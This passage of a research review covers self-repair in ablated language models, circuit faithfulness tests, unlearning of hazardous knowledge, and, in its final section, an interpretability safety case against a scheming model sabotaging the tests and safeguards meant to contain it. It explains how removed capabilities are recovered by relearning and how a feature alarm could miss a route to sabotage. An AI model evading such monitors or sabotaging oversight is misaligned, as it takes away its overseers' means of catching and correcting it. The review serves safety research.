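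The results beyond this circuit are weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with measured repair in 12 further tests covering four kinds of head. The correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads they selected completed a circuit for repeating patterns better than random heads did, and in five of those models they also did better than the next-best heads of the same type. The method is useful for looking for backups once someone knows which components they might be backing up. It can't identify those primary components, and it hasn't yet been shown to rank repair reliably in general.

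### Every ablation as a dose

An ablation compares a component that is on with one that is off. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that this comparison hides how self-repair works, and that researchers should instead vary a component's signal by degrees.

They gave four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights a statement and asked whether it was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's activation with its activation on the partner statement reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 53 to 57%.

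Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is $m$ and their difference is $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of $+1$ leaves the neuron at its normal value, $-1$ gives it the partner's value, and 0 sets it halfway between the two.

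Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, with a midpoint of 4. On a scale where a dose of $+1$ leaves the activation unchanged and $-1$ replaces it with the partner's, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of $-2$ on the true statement, which pushes it well past the value that means "false". On the false statement, it is a dose of $+2$, which strengthens the existing signal. If another pair has activations of 4.5 on the true statement and 3.5 on the false one, the doses are $-8$ and $+8$. Zeroing the neuron is therefore a different intervention on each of the four statements.

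Mean ablation has a milder version of this problem. In GPT-2 small, replacing one name mover's output with the mean gave values outside the range from $-1$ to $+1$ for 40% of sentence pairs, and doing the same to another name mover gave such values for 8%.

Ahmad and colleagues then looked at units in later layers to see how they responded to each dose. (The units were neurons or other directions defined by the weights.) With the core held at a given dose, they gave the later unit the activation it would have on the partner statement in the same altered model, and measured how much of the preference for the right verdict disappeared. A positive result means that the unit was supporting the right verdict, and a negative one that it was working against it. Between $-1$ and $+1$, this contribution followed roughly a straight line:

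$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what unit $r$ contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a positive slope a relay, because its contribution rises and falls with the core's signal, and a unit with a negative slope a counterweight.

For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line on true statements is $-0.33 - 0.73\lambda$. In the normal model ($\lambda = 1$), the neuron subtracts 1.06 points from the correct verdict. At the neutral dose ($\lambda = 0$) it subtracts 0.33, and at full reversal ($\lambda = -1$) it adds 0.40. The line shows that the neuron already opposed the core in the normal model, and that its negative contribution shrank as the core was weakened. A researcher who compared only the two ends would think that the neuron had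 started to compensate after the core failed.

Of the 81 later units that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues had selected units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so 68 of 81 isn't an estimate for the whole model. A nonzero slope doesn't establish that the response is a straight line, so they tested the shape by fitting each line at three doses and using it to predict the response at two doses in between. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. Joining the neighboring measurements and fitting a curve both predicted better, so the true response bends a little. Beyond full reversal, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

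The results are evidence against a sudden switch, in which a backup does nothing until the core is nearly gone. They also suggest that the coupling is built into the network, since units whose weights take input more directly from the core tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). But that measure correlated about equally well with the units' effects in the intact model, so it isn't specific to compensation.

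### One cause of self-repair or several

Ahmad and colleagues present their law as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely. The law explains some of the noise, because if the dose from the same ablation varies between prompts, the response will look erratic even when the underlying relation is smooth. Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses they examined, far below the earlier figure of 30%.

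But a slope describes how much a unit responds, not why. An anti-erasure neuron is the same thing as a counterweight, but a head that copies a name when no other head has copied it could have a negative slope for a different reason. The two studies also ran different experiments. Rushing and Nanda ablated whole heads on ordinary text and measured direct effects, while Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two neurons on a single question format and measured total effects. The new law could be right about true-or-false verdicts without applying to most of the self-repair in the earlier study.

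Ahmad and colleagues tested this law on the indirect-object circuit. They varied the signal in two name movers and examined the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of those were documented backups. The steepest slope by far, $-0.89$, belonged to a head known for suppressing names that the model is about to output. The slopes of the five backups add up to $-0.31$. By this measure, reduced suppression by that one head accounts for more of the compensation than the five backups do.

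This seems to conflict with the picture of dormant backups less than the vocabulary suggests. Gong and colleagues measured the documented backups adding 0.57 points to the right name's advantage before any knockout and 1.68 afterward, so the backups weren't really dormant. Their response also grew as more name movers were removed. A unit with a constant of 0.5 and a slope of $-0.2$ would behave this way, helping by 0.3 points in the normal model and 0.5 at the neutral dose. Its slope is negative even though it never works against the right answer. "Standing opposition" therefore describes the Gemma neuron well but is misleading for a backup that helps a little before the knockout and more after it.

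On either account, a component's importance depends on the state of the others, so researchers need to disturb the main components and observe how the rest respond. Small disturbances have the advantage of keeping the model closer to its normal operation.

### Faithfulness scores and the choice of ablation

The 87% score for the indirect-object circuit also depends on how Wang and colleagues switched off the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in such a test, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, which value to insert and at which words. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. When Miller and colleagues varied the choices for this circuit, some versions of the test gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating edges at the specified words, which best matches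 the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, gave a median well above 100%.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the researcher averages across sentences before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's score advantage is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100% if the researcher averages first. If the researcher computes a percentage for each sentence and then averages those, the circuit scores $(75 + 200)/2 = 137.5\%$. A good average can also hide errors that cancel out, and the indirect-object circuit's scores did vary widely between sentences.

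Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler had generated from a known program. One connection carried only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation erases that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but replacing the signal with one from another input leaves the positions intact, so the connection can be left out. When the reference circuit and the search used the same kind of ablation, all three automatic search methods they tried recovered the circuit perfectly. A circuit therefore depends on the ablation as well as the task, and comparing circuits found with different ablations can be misleading.

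Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Their three strictest tests checked whether a circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other, whether performance without the circuit is unrelated to the full model's performance, and whether every edge is needed. Two circuits that engineers had built into a model passed all three tests, but none of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models did. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, and about 20% of its edges could be removed with little effect on its faithfulness.

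The circuit was still much better than a random one, and removing it did more damage than removing a random set of edges of the same size. But Shi and colleagues also tested larger random sets, and found that when they replaced signals with those from a similar sentence, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit. Replacing every signal gives the model's normal output for the other sentence. Replacing only some of them mixes the two sentences, and the mixture can do worse than either. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from a knockout can't by itself establish a circuit's quality.

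### Comparing search methods

The differences between studies made it hard to tell which search methods were improving. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *MIB*, that fixes the tasks, the models and the replacement inputs. It measures faithfulness as the share of the model's performance that a circuit recovers:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

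where $m$ is the score difference between two answers and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. One metric rewards performance, even above that of the full model. The other measures the average distance from $f = 1$, so it also penalizes a circuit for leaving out components that hurt performance.

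The best methods estimated each edge's effect from gradients, which is much faster than patching the edges one at a time. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a leading method's average distance was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, it rounded to 0.00. A near-perfect score doesn't show that a small circuit is enough, because circuits with more than a tenth of the model's edges make up 90% of the range over which the metric averages.

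Patching every edge exactly had the best score on GPT-2 small, 0.02, but did badly elsewhere. In a model the researchers had trained to contain a known circuit, it ranked the true edges worse than a random ordering. The method is slow, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that they therefore gave it too few examples. They also note that it tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many are missing. One reason it might not is that backup components can compensate for a loss.

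The benchmark also tested whether researchers could find a specific step in the calculation, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. They had little success, since even at the best layer, changing the supposed carry signal in Llama-3.1-8B produced the predicted answer only 66% of the time. The methods may have missed the step, or the model may not carry at all, which would fit the earlier finding that Llama3-8B combines many simple rules. Either way, the researchers did not know how their circuits add, even though the circuits reproduced the model's arithmetic.

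### Several circuits that pass the same test

Even a stable, strict test might not identify a single circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network was small enough to test every circuit, and 85 circuits performed the task perfectly with the rest of the network deleted.

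Each circuit also had many possible explanations. A circuit can compute "exactly one" as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues looked for ways to assign each neuron a logical step consistent with its activity, and found an average of 536 per circuit. The problem grew with the size of the network and shrank somewhat when the network had to learn several tasks. In part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they counted 3,209 working circuits.

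The number of circuits is less alarming than it looks, because the count required only faithfulness. The invented network has six faithful circuits for addition: P and G with either adder or both, each with or without S. Requiring completeness rules out the circuits with a single adder, and requiring minimality rules out those with S. This leaves one circuit, made up of P, both adders and G. Choosing the smallest faithful circuit would not have identified it, because two circuits tie for smallest and each lacks an adder.

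Researchers can't run the full completeness test on a real model, so several circuits may pass the tests they can run. The many explanations for each circuit are a more serious problem, because completeness and minimality don't address them. This matters a great deal to someone who claims to know where and how the model computes its answer, though Méloux and colleagues point out that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model's behavior.

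### What a knockout contributes to a circuit claim

If performance collapses after researchers remove a proposed circuit, the rest of the model can't perform the task under the conditions tested. The circuit must therefore contain at least one part that the behavior depends on. This result is useful because it rules out an independent backup outside the circuit, but it is only weak evidence that the circuit's boundary is in the right place. Removing P and S from the invented network stops addition, even though this pair includes a part with no role in addition and omits both adders.

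Researchers can test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behavior by ablating everything outside it instead of the circuit itself. If the behavior survives, the circuit contains enough to produce it, given whatever constant signals the ablation left in place. Knocking out parts of the circuit can then identify those it doesn't need, provided that researchers also knock them out in combination.

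A small effect from a single knockout is never enough to exclude a component from a circuit. Before excluding one, a researcher should remove it again with the main components already missing or weakened. In the Llama models, an arithmetic circuit based on single knockouts would include the two heads that probably fetch the numbers but omit most of the MLP neurons that seem to do the adding.

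## Unlearning and the removal of capabilities

If a developer tried to permanently remove arithmetic from a Llama model by deleting only the two attention heads that fetch the numbers, a little further training might create a new route to the neurons that seem to do the adding.

Unlearning is the deliberate removal of knowledge or a capability from a trained model. Developers want to remove memorized private details, copyrighted text, and knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They usually start with a "forget set" of examples that the model should no longer handle and a "retain set" of examples that it should still handle. Most methods then train the model further instead of knocking out components. But the usual evidence of success, as with a knockout, is a large fall in the score on one task and small changes on others.

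### Suppressed, cut off or gone

A capability that no longer shows in a model's scores may be in any of three states. It is suppressed if the model still does the computation but something later keeps the result out of the answer. It is cut off if the parts that do the computation are intact but no longer receive what they need, or can no longer pass on their results. It is gone if the weights contain no more of it than if the model had never learned it. The invented network can illustrate all three:

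| State of addition | Change to the network | What remains | What would restore addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | A new part erases every sum before the output | P and both adders | Disabling the new part |
| Cut off | P is missing | Both adders | Rebuilding P |
| Gone | P and both adders are missing | Nothing specific to addition | Rebuilding P and an adder |

The network fails every sum in all three cases, so its score can't distinguish them. In two small Llama models, removing a single head drops WMDP scores to chance. This is probably an example of the second case, since the models seem to have lost a way of answering rather than the knowledge itself.

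### Comparison with a model that never learned it

Whether a model has lost a capability depends on what the model would be like if it had never learned that capability. A model that has never practiced multiplication may learn it quickly if the model can already add. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, therefore compare an unlearned model with an "oracle", a model trained on the same data without anything directly related to the unwanted capability.

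In a relearning test, researchers briefly fine-tune both models on examples of the removed capability and compare how fast they improve. The clean model has to learn the capability from these examples and its general knowledge. If the unlearned model learns faster, it most likely retains something from the original capability.

If $n(M)$ is the number of fine-tuning steps that model $M$ needs to reach a fixed level of performance, the share of relearning that the unlearned model skips is

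$$s = 1 - \frac{n(M_{\text{unlearned}})}{n(M_{\text{clean}})}$$

We would expect $s$ to be near 0 if the capability is gone, and a value near 1 means that the capability was easy to recover. But $s$ is not the percentage of knowledge that remains, because a few steps might restore access to a lot of knowledge or only a little.

Lee and colleagues used relearning to show that a model's outputs reveal little about which capabilities remain after unlearning. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly. Judged by its output on such text, the bilingual model no longer knew Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much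 faster. They got the same result with models that were supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

The altered model behaved just like one that had never learned Korean, which is about as complete a collapse as a knockout could produce. Yet its weights still contained something that made Korean easy to relearn.

Slow relearning is weaker evidence that a capability was removed than fast relearning is that it survived. A model with damaged general abilities may learn everything slowly, so researchers should also compare it with a clean model whose general performance is equally poor. And if one method fails to recover the capability, another may still succeed.

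Another difficulty is that fine-tuning can teach the model the facts being tested. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger avoided this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). After unlearning a set of facts, they fine-tuned the model on some of them and tested it on the others. They divided the facts so that knowing one group would help as little as possible with the other. The models recovered about 88% of their original accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence that the methods of the time failed to remove knowledge from the weights. That conclusion is fair even without a clean model, because the fine-tuning may only have restored the model's ability to answer questions of that kind, but the facts in its answers must already have been in the weights.

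Researchers seldom have a clean model, because getting one requires training a large model from scratch on data that excludes the material. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, instead look for signs of knowledge in a model's internal values. They take a question about Harry Potter, remove the identifying details, and subtract the internal values for the anonymous version from those for the original. If a model has learned the subject, these differences should point in similar directions across questions. In ten models, the directions were much more consistent for Harry Potter than for authors invented for a benchmark.

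After unlearning, knowledge was harder to recover by prompting from models with more scattered differences (a rank correlation of −0.51). However, Peleg and colleagues found that the direction of the relationship depended on the recovery method. The measure may be useful for a quick first check, but it can't yet replace a relearning test.

### Why unlearned models relearn quickly

Xiao and colleagues trace fast relearning to the directions in which unlearning changes a model's activations. They recorded the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's MLPs on the forget set and ranked directions by how much the outputs varied along them. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Standard unlearning changed the outputs mostly along the dominant directions.

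They then measured how much of each change relearning reversed. Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the internal values in the original model, after unlearning and after relearning, and let $v_k$ be direction $k$. The recovery ratio is

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}$$

It equals 1 if relearning reversed the whole change in that direction and 0 if it reversed none. It was often above 0.9 for dominant directions and much lower for minor ones. In a simplified mathematical analysis, they derive

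$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. If $cT = 1$, relearning reverses 95% of the change along a direction with a variance of 3, but only about 10% along one with a variance of 0.1. Doubling the number of steps raises these figures to 99.8% and 18%.

The dominant directions represent what the forget examples have in common, while the minor ones represent more of what distinguishes them. This may explain why Deeb and Roger could recover facts that weren't in their fine-tuning data. If unlearning mainly shifts what all the facts share, fine-tuning on some of them can reverse the shift for the rest.

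Newer methods avoid the dominant directions. One, CIR, removes them from each update to the weights. Xiao and colleagues' method, MCU, removes them from the internal values that the unlearning objective uses. They tested both with two standard methods: RMU, which pushes the internal values for forget examples towards a random direction, and MLP Breaking, which makes MLP outputs unlike the originals. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WMDP questions left out of the fine-tuning data.

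| Method | Cybersecurity, before and after relearning | Biology, before and after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7, 54.6 | 26.7, 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3, 55.8 | 29.9, 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2, 37.2 | 22.1, 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9, 31.6 | 22.8, 26.4 |

The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology, where guessing would score about 25%. After relearning, the model unlearned with RMU had therefore regained 91% of its original advantage over guessing in cybersecurity and 64% in biology. The model unlearned with MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU together had regained 20% and 4%.

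Most of that improvement came from CIR, an earlier method. Without CIR, adding MCU to RMU lowered the cybersecurity score after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9%. The choice of directions still matters. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones, the score after relearning was 37.6% rather than 31.6%.

Unlearning has improved since 2024. A biology score close to chance after relearning is much better evidence of removal than a low score before it. But these experiments tested resistance to relearning, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial prompts or other methods might still recover the knowledge.

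### Whether finding the location first helps

Many unlearning methods first look for the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge, then change only those. If the localization is right, this should remove more of the knowledge and do less damage to everything else.

Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues tested the idea in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025). Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) write in *LACUNA* that Lee's team showed that successful unlearning doesn't depend causally on changing the weights that localization methods select. Das and Roy (2026) describe the finding slightly differently in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, saying that the selected weights aren't necessarily the only ones through which unlearning can work. Either way, the finding resembles the earlier one that causal tracing doesn't identify the best place to edit a fact.

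This result may mean that localization doesn't help even when it is right, or that the methods selected the wrong weights. To tell which, researchers need a model in which they already know where the knowledge is. They can't establish that location with another localization method, because that would only show whether the two methods agree.

Boglioni and colleagues made such models by controlling which weights could change during training. They divided 1,200 synthetic people into six groups. Each person had details such as an email address, a birth city and a phone number. They assigned each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, and training on a person's details could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. Training on ordinary text could change any weight. They did this with models of 1 billion and 7 billion weights, then used existing unlearning methods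 to remove details from three groups while keeping details from the other three.

To measure localization, they scored each weight by how unlearning had changed it, for example by the size of the change or by whether unlearning reversed the change from training. A method's precision is the probability that a random weight from the target groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. For each method, they used the scoring rule that favored it most.

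On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO was the most precise of the three existing methods, with a precision of 0.515. OracleGrad, which Boglioni and colleagues gave the list of target weights, reached 0.915. Judged by its outputs, SimNPO did almost as well as OracleGrad, so looking only at outputs would have missed the difference in where the two methods changed the model.

The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other synthetic people and repeatedly asked for the email addresses that unlearning should have removed. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which choose where to edit, left many addresses recoverable. SimNPO left fewer, and OracleGrad left the fewest. For numerical details, however, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad did, so a method with poor localization can sometimes do as well as one that edits the right weights.

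The low precision scores are weaker evidence against localization than they appear, because the target weights were scattered at random through the model, while existing methods look for meaningful units such as layers or modules. Even a method that correctly identifies the layers where a model normally stores facts couldn't pick out randomly scattered weights within them. OracleGrad also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so knowing the right weights may not explain all of its advantage. The experiment does show convincingly that good forgetting scores don't establish whether a method changed the weights where training had put the knowledge.

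Das and Roy's method, LOCUS, has more encouraging results. They pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same technical topic, then copy activations between the two in both directions. Each module $l$ receives the score

$$C_l = C_l^{\text{nec}} + \beta\, C_l^{\text{suf}}$$

The first term is how far the preference for the right answer falls when the module gets its activation from the harmless question. The second, weighted by $\beta$ (set to 1), is how far that preference rises when the swap is reversed. LOCUS then edits a small share of the weights in the highest-scoring modules, while trying to avoid directions that matter for general performance.

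In Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered the average score on the three WMDP subjects from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general performance. Training against the forget set without restricting the weights gave a similar WMDP score, 39.8%, but kept only 87.4%.

As a control, Das and Roy also compared the modules they had selected with random sets of the same size. When they intervened on a small number of modules, the selected ones generally lowered WMDP scores more. The difference shrank as the sets grew, because a large random set is likely to include some important modules. Across three models, the top 20% of modules accounted for between 47% and 58% of the total effect. That is more than an even spread would give, but the effect was still far from confined to a small, self-contained location.

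The removal was also specific. The version of LOCUS aimed at biology cut the biology score from 64.8% to 37.8%, but the cybersecurity and chemistry scores each fell by less than one point. All three tests are multiple choice, so LOCUS is unlikely to have simply damaged the model's way of choosing an answer.

Relearning was slower than with the other methods Das and Roy tested, but the capability did return:

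| Qwen3-8B on WMDP biology | After unlearning | After 25 relearning steps | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted training against the forget set | 38.9% | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 44.5% | 58.4% |

By the end, the LOCUS model had regained about 76% of the accuracy it had lost, compared with 99% for the other. Das and Roy therefore claim that LOCUS makes the capability harder to recover, not that it permanently deletes it. Their relearning tests compared LOCUS with less selective methods rather than with random sets of modules. LOCUS also differs from those methods in the directions it removes and the training it uses afterwards, so localization may not be the reason for the slower recovery.

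Das and Roy also trained probes to read the right biology answer from the model's middle layers. The probes succeeded about 68% of the time after the less selective methods but only 31.5% after LOCUS, which is close to guessing. Das and Roy interpret the low probe accuracy as erasure of the concepts themselves. But the model still answered 37.8% of the questions correctly, so it must have kept some knowledge that the probes didn't detect.

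The findings on LACUNA and LOCUS are compatible because they concern different kinds of location. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether unlearning changes the weights in which training put the knowledge. Das and Roy's random control tested whether intervening on the selected modules hurts performance more than intervening on others. P would easily pass that control in the invented network, although it only reads the numbers. Localizing first can therefore help a developer lower a score with less damage to other capabilities, even if the selected modules only provide access to knowledge stored elsewhere.

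Collateral damage also depends on how the model represents the knowledge. If the invented network also used P for subtraction, no method could remove P without harming both tasks. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this idea on six language models with 254 million weights each. They trained all six on the same Wikipedia text, but varied the share of training steps, from 0 to 100%, that used a technique for separating biology from other subjects. They then applied the same three unlearning methods to every model.

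At an equal level of forgetting, two of the unlearning methods did about four times less damage to other knowledge in the models with the most separate representations than in the most entangled model. The third did 1.3 times less. The text and the methods were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the models. Wybitul and colleagues caution that their training technique may have changed more than entanglement. It was originally designed to confine a subject to a small part of the network, so the less entangled models probably also had more localized biology knowledge.

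### Making a capability local before removing it

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) develops selective gradient masking, a technique for removing capabilities. It reserves some of a model's parameters for a capability before training starts and deletes them afterwards, instead of searching the finished model for the capability.

They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, where articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. When the model trained on a biology article, only the reserved weights could change. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. For the remaining articles, every weight could change. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

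They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. They did the same with a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU and with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Share of relearning skipped |
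|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 350 | 0 (the comparison model) |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 0 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 7% |
| RMU | 50 | 86% |

The weak filter's result shows that how clean a model is depends on how thoroughly its training data was filtered. The weak filter left in articles on medicine, which contain some biology, and this gave the model trained on them a small head start.

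This knockout is much better evidence about location than an ordinary one. In a finished model, a collapse may mean that the researcher removed a supporting component, disturbed later layers with an unfamiliar zero, or missed a backup. Shilov and colleagues' training makes each of these less likely. Training on labelled biology articles could change only the reserved part, so that part should contain most of what the model learned from them. The rest of the model had often run with the reserved part set to zero, so a zero there wasn't unfamiliar. If the reserved part had been only a route to biology knowledge elsewhere, or if a suppressed copy had survived, brief fine-tuning should have restored the knowledge, as it did after RMU.

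A copy could still have formed from biology in unlabelled articles. Shilov and colleagues measured this kind of leakage in a smaller bilingual model from which they removed Spanish. When they left 20% of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Once the reserved part had begun to specialize in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed that part too.

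The model may relearn slowly partly because its general performance is slightly worse. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models with equally poor general performance, its later progress matched that of the weakly filtered model. This makes it less certain that the model resists relearning as well as a strictly filtered one, but the gap from RMU is far too large for general performance to explain.

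The method needs about 5 or 6% more compute to reach the same general performance, and developers must choose the capability before they train the model. The models were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous capabilities, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. Someone could also put the missing information in the prompt. Because the researchers chose where the model would store biology knowledge, the result doesn't show that ordinary training would store it in a comparably small part of the model.

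### Distillation after unlearning

Developers can also remove a capability from a finished model without knowing where it is. In distillation, they train one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues found that a bilingual model trained to match a clean model's outputs kept a head start in relearning Korean. A student trained on the same outputs from random initial weights learned Korean about as slowly as the clean model, so the head start had come from the bilingual model's old weights.

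Developers rarely have a clean model to use as a teacher, so the next experiments used unlearned models instead. With each of three unlearning methods, the student relearned the unwanted capability more slowly than its teacher did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a clean model. The results were worse when the teacher was poorly unlearned. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% for the best method's teacher, and the RMU student was less resistant to relearning.

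Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. If $\theta$ is the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is random noise, the damaged weights are

$$\theta' = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. The undamaged model then serves as the teacher for the damaged one. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of what unlearning left behind but lengthens the repair. At the strongest settings, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a clean model, and producing it took 60 to 80% of the computing needed to train a clean one. The method required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

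This procedure damages every weight by the same rule, so its success doesn't depend on any localization claim. The repair restores the capabilities present in the teacher's outputs, and mostly fails to restore a capability that no longer appears in them.

The method also slowed relearning on WMDP biology and cybersecurity in Gemma-2-2B, though the repaired model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired it too briefly, using an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. Developers who already distill large models into cheaper ones could apply unlearning to the large model first at little extra cost.

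## Safety cases that rest on knockout results

A developer that has disabled a dangerous capability may still have to convince regulators, customers or its own managers that the model is safe to use. A written argument for this is called a safety case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes a British defense standard that defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

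The last part of that definition is hard to satisfy with knockout results. A collapse shows that a model fails at something under the conditions tested, so the developer has to explain why the result would also hold in use.

### From test models to the deployed model

Roger Grosse outlined a safety case built on interpretability in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a November 2024 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting on their own. The post addresses the risk of sabotage, in which such a model deliberately undermines the tests and safeguards meant to contain it. Grosse presents the arguments as hypothetical examples, not company policy, and concedes that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk."

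The interpretability argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal values as a combination of a few active "features", and give each feature a meaning.
2. They identify features of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan.
3. They build deliberately misaligned test models, known as model organisms, and find that ablating such a feature stops the dangerous behavior.
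4. A red team tries to build a misaligned model that escapes detection, and fails.
5. Therefore the deployed model can't sabotage the organization or undermine oversight without activating the features that the developer is watching.

Step 3 follows one critic's reading of how the sketch connects features to sabotage. Under the sketch, the developer would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one if these features were active more than a few times in use.

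The gap is between steps 3 and 5. Let $M_1, \dots, M_n$ be the test models, $M$ the deployed model and $F$ the feature. The experiments show that

$$M_i \text{ sabotages, but } M_i \setminus F \text{ does not, for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

while the safety case needs

$$M \text{ sabotages on input } x \;\Rightarrow\; F \text{ is active on } x, \text{ for every } x$$

The first line means that one route to sabotage was necessary in the cases tested. The second means that the deployed model has no other route, which is close to the definition of exclusivity for a set of components.

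A knockout doesn't show whether the feature does the planning or only supplies something that planning requires, but the developer doesn't need to know that to use the feature as an alarm. In the invented network, an alarm on P, which reads the numbers, would go off at every sum even though P never adds. A supporting component works as an alarm if every route to the behavior passes through it. But if the deployed model can sabotage by a route that none of the test models used, the alarm may not go off.

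### How much the test models can show

The critic who reconstructed step 3 accepted that ablation gives some evidence about which features contribute to sabotage, but saw no reason to think it could show with near certainty that those features are necessary. Some unknown combination of features might also produce sabotage. The researchers might have missed relevant features, or the behavior might depend on something that features describe badly. The critic also expected the evidence to weaken as models became more capable, because they could find more ways to cause harm.

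Another commenter replied by describing when the evidence would be good. If researchers found a feature that was necessary for every case of defection in a diverse and realistic set of test models, and did so with very little optimization on those cases, the commenter would be more than 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt by a scheming ASL-4 model. Combined with convincing proof of guilt and a shutdown, this would cut the risk from deployment more than fivefold.

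The reply defends a weaker claim than the one in step 5, so both commenters can be right. How much protection 80% provides depends on where the other 20% comes from. Suppose a model would attempt sabotage 100 times if not stopped, and the developer shuts it down at the first detection. If each attempt has its own 20% chance of escaping notice, an average of 0.25 attempts go undetected. If there is instead a 20% chance that the model has a route that never activates the feature, the average is 20. The critic's objection concerns the second kind of failure. Even then the risk falls fivefold, a worthwhile reduction, but a developer couldn't describe such a model as unable to commit sabotage.

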